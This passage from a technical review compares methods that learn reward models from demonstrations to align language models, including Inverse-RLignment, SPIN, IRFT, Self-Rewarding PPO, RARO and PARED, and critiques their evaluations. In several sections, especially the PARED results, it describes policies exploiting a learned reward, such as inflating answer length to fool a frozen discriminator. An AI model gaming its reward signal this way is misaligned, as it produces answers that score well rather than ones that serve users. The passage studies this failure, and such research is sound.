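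The Helpful result is slightly less convincing because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers. Init-SFT rewards the changes that GPT-4's demonstrations produced in the model, so a judge that favours its own style would tend to favour Init-SFT over a reward model based on human preferences. The bias should be modest, because both reward models chose from the same SFT model's answers. The Harmless result doesn't depend on GPT-4's preferences, because the golden reward model, which also put Init-SFT ahead, had no GPT-4 ratings in its training data.

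The ties are another reason for caution. When GPT-4 compared the two reward models' choices, its verdict depended on the order of the answers in about a third of cases. Swapping the order keeps this from favouring either model, but the ties suggest that many of the chosen answers were about equally good, or that GPT-4 couldn't identify the better one.

### How hard the test pushed the reward

A learned reward is an imperfect guide, and optimizing it too hard can make answers worse even as their reward rises. Sun and van der Schaar describe their GPT-4 comparison as a stress test, in which selection moved the answers about 10 nats of KL divergence away from the SFT model. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when one uses natural logarithms.)

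This number does not fit the rest of the paper. Suppose that a fraction u of the SFT model's answers score below a given answer. Best-of-N then makes that answer N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The largest N the paper mentions is 1,000, for which the formula gives 5.9 nats, and ties between answers could only lower that figure. Reaching 10 nats would take an N of about 60,000. One possible explanation is a mix-up of formulas, since the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is 9.97. The test was probably milder than the paper states. The golden scores up to N = 50 correspond to only 2.9 nats.

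The published scores also come entirely from best-of-N, which generates N answers for every prompt. The revised paper includes a chart comparing more methods and reports that the reward works well regardless of how the policy is optimized. But its score tables contain no results for PPO, which is meant to train a model to give a good answer on the first try.

Sun and van der Schaar acknowledge that limited computing power restricted them to models of at most two billion parameters, and that some runs still took more than 45 hours. They also warn that a policy could over-optimize their reward model, and suggest combining it with a reward model trained on preferences so that each can catch the other's errors.

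### The comparison with SPIN

The most obvious competitor was SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which also improves an SFT model using only demonstrations. Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* in January 2024, four months before Inverse-RLignment.

In each round, the current model π_t answers the prompts in the demonstration dataset. A new model π then trains to favour the demonstration y over the current model's answer y′, by minimizing the average of

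−log σ( λ log[ π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ] − λ log[ π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x) ] )

The new model then becomes the current model, and the process repeats. This is the DPO loss, with demonstrations always in the role of the preferred answer. The number λ controls how far the model moves in a round. Chen and colleagues show that an ideal round produces

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · ( d^β(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )^(1/λ)

This has the same form as the optimal policy for the log-ratio reward, but with a different ratio in the brackets. SPIN's ratio compares the demonstrator with the current model, so once they match, it is 1 for every answer and learning stops. The log-ratio reward doesn't change as the policy improves, so it can push the policy past the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SPIN's fixed target limits its performance.

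SPIN had good results on a larger model than those in Inverse-RLignment. Chen and colleagues started from a seven-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on 200,000 conversations, and reused 50,000 prompts from those conversations. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains in each round, while more SFT on the full dataset added less than one point. After two rounds, SPIN outperformed a version of the same model trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4.

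Sun and van der Schaar first discussed SPIN without testing it, then added a comparison in the revised paper. On Harmless, SPIN scored 1.753, 1.747 and 1.769 after its first three rounds. Their method scored 2.171 at N = 10 and 2.333 at N = 50. They conclude that their method surpasses the demonstrations and SPIN does not, but all three SPIN scores on Harmless are higher than the demonstrations' 1.704.

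The comparison also seems unequal. The table gives N for Init-SFT but not for SPIN, so SPIN was apparently scored on one answer per prompt, while the Init-SFT reward model was used to select from as many as 50. Any useful reward model would raise SPIN's score by selecting from 50 of its answers. Even at N = 2, Init-SFT's score of 1.901 is well above SPIN's, but it still came from two answers per prompt rather than one. Comparing the training methods would require giving SPIN the same number of samples, or training a policy on the Init-SFT reward and scoring its first answer.

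The scores do illustrate a limit of SPIN, which pulls a model towards the demonstrations. The SFT model started at 1.785, already above the demonstrations, so SPIN had no room to improve it on this measure. After each round of SPIN, the model scored slightly below that starting point. But this case is unusual because it depends on the doubtful finding that GPT-2 had outperformed GPT-4.

### Workshops, rejections and the revision

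Sun and van der Schaar presented versions of the work at two workshops in 2024. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) appeared in a workshop on models of human feedback at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Another version appeared in the Reinforcement Learning Beyond Rewards workshop at the Reinforcement Learning Conference. Workshops are for discussing early work, and acceptance to one means less than acceptance to the main conference.

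Two full submissions of the paper were rejected, according to an appendix to the January 2025 revision. Sun and van der Schaar write that all four reviewers of the first submission recommended acceptance, but the paper was rejected for lacking sufficient comparisons with SPIN. In the second round, a reviewer gave a very low rating and questioned whether anything in the paper was new, pointing to an anonymous submission to another conference. They report that the decision named lack of novelty as the paper's only weakness.

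This is only the authors' account, and they don't name the venues. The first objection was fair, since SPIN was already public and used the same kind of data for the same purpose. The second seems harsher if the authors' dates are right, because they posted their paper more than five months before the other group submitted its own.

Sun and van der Schaar answered both objections in the revision. After the first rejection, they added the SPIN scores, a missing proof and the step-by-step algorithm. After the second, they added the log-ratio reward and a longer argument for training an explicit reward model. They argue that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a reward model may work better on unfamiliar prompts than a policy trained directly, as in DPO or SPIN. They cite other researchers' work to support this but don't test it themselves.

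### The claim to be first

According to the same appendix, the work was the first to align large language models using inverse reinforcement learning and demonstrations. Whether that is true depends on how strictly one defines "align", because researchers had used inverse reinforcement learning to generate text years earlier. The *inverse reinforcement learning* page of Ecosyste.ms, a software index, lists code for a 2018 conference paper titled *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. TextGAIL had also trained a pretrained language model on a reward learned from human-written examples.

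Sun and van der Schaar say that earlier adversarial text generation systems mostly produced text in a particular format, such as stories, while theirs is meant to capture what users want. They also point out that their reward model needs no repeated adversarial training. These differences are real, but the first concerns the application more than the technique, and the second is a simplification borrowed from T-REX.

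Several similar methods for aligning chatbots appeared close together. SPIN came earlier and learned from demonstrations alone, with a reward implicit in the policy, though Chen and colleagues described it as self-play. Li and colleagues posted a method for learning rewards from demonstrations in the same month as Inverse-RLignment, and Wulfmeier and colleagues followed later in 2024 with a paper that cites it. Sun had already set out the theory in a note of March 2024, which supports the claim that the idea was independent. It is therefore reasonable to claim only that Inverse-RLignment was among the first papers to present chatbot alignment explicitly as inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations, and that its choice of training data for the reward model appears to be new.

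The revised paper links to an anonymous copy of the code and demonstrations. The installable software package promised in that revision does not seem to have appeared, nor does a later journal or main-conference version of the paper.

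## Later work on rewards from demonstrations, 2024 to 2026

Sun and van der Schaar trained their reward model once, kept it fixed, and published scores only for best-of-N with small models. They left open whether retraining the reward as the policy improves helps, and whether reinforcement learning against such a reward works on larger models, but other groups have since tried both.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

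One attempt appeared in the same month as Inverse-RLignment. Li, Zeng and colleagues, in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (NeurIPS 2024), kept the SFT objective but added a condition. The policy must be the best one for some reward r, given a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model. That best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so training can adjust r and let the policy follow. The demonstrations become more probable when the reward model's parameters move in the direction

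(1/β) · ( E_β[ ∇r(x,y) ] − E_π[ ∇r(x,y′) ] )

where E_β averages over the demonstrator's answers y, E_π averages over the policy's own answers y′, and ∇r is the change in parameters that raises a score fastest. Each step therefore raises the reward for demonstrations and lowers it for what the model currently writes. The policy then moves towards the new reward, and the process repeats.

Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a single demonstration and three possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. SFT gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 100%. If the reward is limited to between 0 and R, their method gives that answer a probability of e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)). With R/β = 2, this is 79%, and the other two answers get about 11% each. The benefit depends on the limit. If the reward is unlimited, choosing r = β log(π/π_ref) makes any policy π optimal,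 so the optimality condition excludes no policy and the solution is the same as for SFT. Any improvement must then come from restrictions on the reward model or from the training process.

The same formula for r leads to SPIN, which is thus a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Substituting the formula into the update removes the separate reward model and leaves a difference between two log-ratios, one for the demonstration and one for the model's own answer. Li and colleagues pass this difference through a logistic function to keep training stable, which gives the SPIN loss. They make this argument in a discussion, not as a formal theorem. Their implicit method, IRFT, is the same as SPIN if the model answers all the prompts, trains on those answers, and only then generates new ones.

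IRFT can also generate new answers more often than SPIN, but this made little difference. On a seven-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT, the best IRFT setting raised the average over six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03, compared with 61.02 after two rounds of SPIN.

RFT, the version with an explicit reward model, is closer to Inverse-RLignment in practice than in theory. To save computation, Li and colleagues trained the reward model once, with demonstrations as positives and the starting model's answers as negatives, and then optimized the policy against it. Similar pairings had failed for Sun and van der Schaar, but here the policy scored higher than SFT on the same demonstrations.

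The choice of data probably explains the success. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model on the about 160,000 preferred answers in HH-RLHF. They then used a public reward model to select the 10,000 best-scoring answers as demonstrations. The demonstrations and the model's answers therefore had similar styles and differed mainly in quality. But they also graded the results with the same reward model, which was trained on human preferences. The experiment shows that a learned reward can recover the standard used to select a set of examples, but not that preference data is unnecessary, since the standard came from preferences.

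Wulfmeier and colleagues (September 2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to a fixed set of demonstrations, without generating new answers during training, and found that it preserved more variety than SFT. Siliang Zeng, who had worked on RFT, led a March 2025 paper whose method retrains the reward model in rounds, each time treating the demonstrations as preferred answers and the current policy's answers as rejected ones.

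*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a later tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), reports results for this repeated version, starting from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model that had been through SFT. The model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions marked out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. With SPIN, it scored 6.16 after one round and 3.29 after two. The second SPIN score looks like the result of a failed training run, because Chen and colleagues' SPIN scores kept rising in later rounds. The gap of 0.17 after one round is therefore the fairer comparison.

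Zeng and colleagues also trained a reward model on both demonstrations and preferences. It identified the better answer in 72.6% of cases on a standard test, compared with 71.2% for a model trained on preferences alone. In a July 2025 review, Sun and van der Schaar likewise treated both demonstrations and preferences as sources of reward data.

### The log-ratio reward with PPO

In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train models with seven and eight billion parameters. They used the same log-ratio reward as Sun and van der Schaar's January 2025 revision, with the pretrained model as the initial model.

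Zhang and colleagues call it the coherent reward and credit the idea to Watson and colleagues, who developed coherent soft imitation learning. In their main text, they cite Sun and van der Schaar only as an example of work that trains a reward model and a policy through a complicated two-level optimization. This describes Inverse-RLignment poorly, because its revised version includes the same shortcut.

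The experiment began with SFT on about 326,000 demonstrations from a public collection. PPO then used prompts from UltraFeedback, a different dataset, to test whether the reward would work on unfamiliar prompts. SPIN can't use such prompts, because it needs a demonstration for each one. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

| Method | Instruction following | School maths | Chat win rate | Chat win rate, adjusted for length |
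|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 2 passes | 42.45 | 46.47 | 4.60 | 8.95 |
| SFT, 6 passes | 39.21 | 29.04 | 4.97 | 9.75 |
| SPIN | 45.08 | 42.99 | 4.29 | 5.81 |
| SFT, then PPO on the log-ratio | 47.60 | 46.93 | 13.23 | 12.47 |

More SFT on the same data made the model much worse at maths, while PPO on the log-ratio improved or preserved every score in the table. This is good evidence that the log-ratio can be used to train a policy, in addition to selecting answers. On Llama 3 8B, PPO on the log-ratio also raised the instruction-following score from 28.42 to 41.49, compared with 31.06 for PPO with a public reward model trained on preferences.

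The chat scores are less impressive. The raw win rate nearly tripled, but the length-adjusted win rate rose much less, which suggests that part of the gain came from longer answers. A second experiment supports this. Zhang and colleagues added 9,000 GPT-4 demonstrations to the SFT data and ran PPO again. The raw chat win rate rose from 16.21 to 21.18 for Mistral and from 14.29 to 23.48 for Llama, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly for both. Sun and van der Schaar's caps on answer length would have hidden this problem.

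It is also unclear how strongly training optimized the reward. Zhang and colleagues set the coefficient of the drift penalty to 0.2 or 0.5. If the penalty measured drift from the SFT model, as is usual, the ideal policy would repeat SFT's change to the base model five times at 0.2 or twice at 0.5. But PPO made only two passes over the prompts at very low learning rates, so it probably stopped far short of that policy. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when a policy optimizes the log-ratio hard. Zhang and colleagues warn that the reward may generalize poorly if the base model is weak or the demonstrations are bad.

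In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) subtracted a different baseline, the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT, and rewarded each token separately. The resulting models won between 55% and 67% of comparisons with their SFT counterparts, depending on the model and benchmark.

### Joint training on reasoning tasks

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used the adversarial training that Sun and van der Schaar had avoided. They criticized the earlier work for not achieving stable joint training and for not testing tasks that require reasoning. Developers usually train reasoning with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, but Cai and colleagues wanted a method for tasks that have expert answers and no verifier.

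Their method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it receives the question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and reasons about which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and a smaller reward for a tie. The policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and some reward for a tie. Reinforcement learning improves both roles at once.

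Each design choice addresses a weakness of adversarial training. A critic that judges one answer at a time ends up guessing when the policy gets close to the expert, which adds noise to the policy's reward. Comparing two answers is easier, and the critic can declare a tie instead of guessing. In one setting that worked well, the critic received a reward of 0.55 for a tie, so choosing an answer had a higher expected reward only when the choice had more than a 55% chance of being right. The critic also keeps training on old answers so that it doesn't forget earlier mistakes.

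Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with three tasks: Countdown, in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems; and poetry writing, for which GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Wins against expert poems, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
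| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

These gains over SFT are much larger than those in most of the chat experiments. One reason may be that these demonstrations contain answers without the reasoning behind them. SFT can teach a model to produce such answers but not how to work them out, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model discover reasoning that leads to them. The source problem should also be milder on the maths tasks, because a correct answer leaves less room for style than a chatbot reply does. Poems have no correct answer to limit style in this way, and the poetry result depends on GPT-5's preferences.

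The critic is also useful after training, when it can choose among a model's answers as a learned reward does in best-of-N. When the 1.5B model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic picked one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%.

RARO's ablations, which remove one component at a time, partly support Sun and van der Schaar's caution. With a critic that judged single answers, the 1.5B model scored 36.9% on DeepMath, barely above the 35.7% for SFT. Without the store of old answers, it scored 35.4%. Adversarial training would therefore have brought little benefit without the added components. However, none of these ablations froze the critic, so they don't show how much of the improvement required joint training.

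### A discriminator with eight features

DR-IRL, presented at ICLR in 2026, learned separate reward models from demonstrations for different categories of harm, and scaled the reward by each example's difficulty. PARED, which Wiliński and colleagues posted in July 2026 and revised in October, instead used a very simple reward model. It also directly compared frozen and retrained discriminators, which RARO did not.

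PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, given by another language model, Gemma 3 27B. Five describe the answer's mix of topics, based on word counts, and the last is its length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, so a developer can read its coefficients to see which features it rewards. The discriminator compares the demonstrations directly with the policy's answers. Its reward is log D, where D is the probability it assigns to an answer having come from the demonstrator.

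The main experiment again used HH-RLHF. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained models with their starting model on 400 test prompts per audience. It judged each pair of responses in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs for which its choice changed with the order.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
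|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Gemma's two scores only | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| SFT, then Gemma's two scores only | 73.8% | 75.9% |

On Qwen, PARED improved the SFT model, which suggests that SFT had not captured everything useful in the demonstrations. PARED also scored higher than DPO, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. When started from the original model instead, PARED did worse than SFT, so it works better as an addition to SFT than as a replacement.

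Two of PARED's features contain another model's judgement of quality, so its signal does not come from demonstrations alone. In the rows for "Gemma's two scores only", the policy maximized the average of those two scores, without a discriminator. Without SFT, this worked as well as PARED on Qwen. After SFT, PARED was much better, so the demonstrations did supply useful information about how to weigh the features. On the smaller Gemma model, however, the two scores alone beat PARED both with and without SFT. The evidence that learning a reward from the demonstrations helps therefore comes mainly from the Qwen results. In a further Qwen test, with different prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED without SFT had a 71.7% win rate against the starting model, compared with 56.1% for SFT alone.

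PARED was less effective for choosing answers. In a best-of-16 test with a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, its choices beat a random alternative 58.2% of the time. Yet the same discriminators scored a random demonstration higher than a random GPT-OSS-20B answer about 87% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much.

The source problem offers another explanation. In a control test, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without. The discriminators' score fell from about 87% to 68%, where 50% is chance. Much of their success seems to have come from differences between the two models, even though the discriminators received only eight features. Some of those differences could reflect real quality, but they don't help choose between answers from the same model.

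Wiliński and colleagues then tested what happens if the discriminator stays frozen, as it did in Inverse-RLignment. In the standard version of PARED, it keeps retraining on the policy's recent answers. These are the win rates for Qwen against the starting model:

| Features | Starting point | Frozen discriminator | Retrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, including length | SFT model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
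| Eight, including length | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Seven, without length | SFT model | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |

The failure in the first row was due to length. The frozen discriminator gave higher scores to longer answers, so the policy's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored a demonstration above one of the policy's answers in just 8% of pairs. With retraining, the policy's answers averaged 648 tokens at the end, and the discriminator could barely distinguish them from the demonstrations.

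Freezing was harmless when the discriminator had no access to length. This is reassuring for Inverse-RLignment, which also limited answer length. But its neural classifier reads the whole text and could reward many other unlisted shortcuts. PARED's failure also shows why a reward with good best-of-N scores may still be unsafe for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N could not have chosen 1,480-token answers unless the SFT model had already written some.

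### Remedies for the source problem

Sun and van der Schaar's remedy, which replaces the positive examples with the SFT model's answers, needs the fewest resources, but it removes only the differences that SFT failed to teach. If the demonstrations are long and SFT makes the model write longer answers, the reward also favours length. This may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' chat results.

PARED's discriminator receives only chosen features, which contain no information about verb choice or formatting habits, so it cannot reward either directly. But someone has to choose those features, and the reward can't capture any strength of the demonstrations that the features omit. Scoring qualities like helpfulness also requires a judge, and most available judges learned from preference data or from other models that did. Wiliński and colleagues report a similar problem with length in VARL,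 a method from another group. Its discriminator exploited length and destabilized training when it read whole stories, but training was more stable with summarized features.

Retraining the discriminator as the policy learns the demonstrator's style eventually removes the reward for style. In the earlier invented example, Init-Demo scored a bad answer in the demonstrator's style at 2.47 and a good answer in the model's own style at −1.48. Suppose the policy then adopts the style in 95% of its answers, as the demonstrator does, but still gives good answers only 20% of the time. A retrained discriminator would score the bad answer at log(0.095/0.76), or −2.08, and the good one at log(0.045/0.01), or 1.50, because the policy and the demonstrator now differ only in quality. A frozen discriminator would still score the bad answer at 2.47.

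The drawback is that the policy learns the demonstrator's style even when that style is unwanted. The reward also fades as the policy approaches the demonstrator, as it does in SPIN, whereas a fixed reward can push the policy further, which may make it better or worse.

The remedies can also substitute for one another. In PARED, retraining raised the win rate by 27.7 points when the SFT-trained policy could exploit length, but by only 0.9 points when it could not. How changing the positives compares with the other two remedies is less clear, because neither RARO nor PARED used an Init-SFT reward as a baseline.
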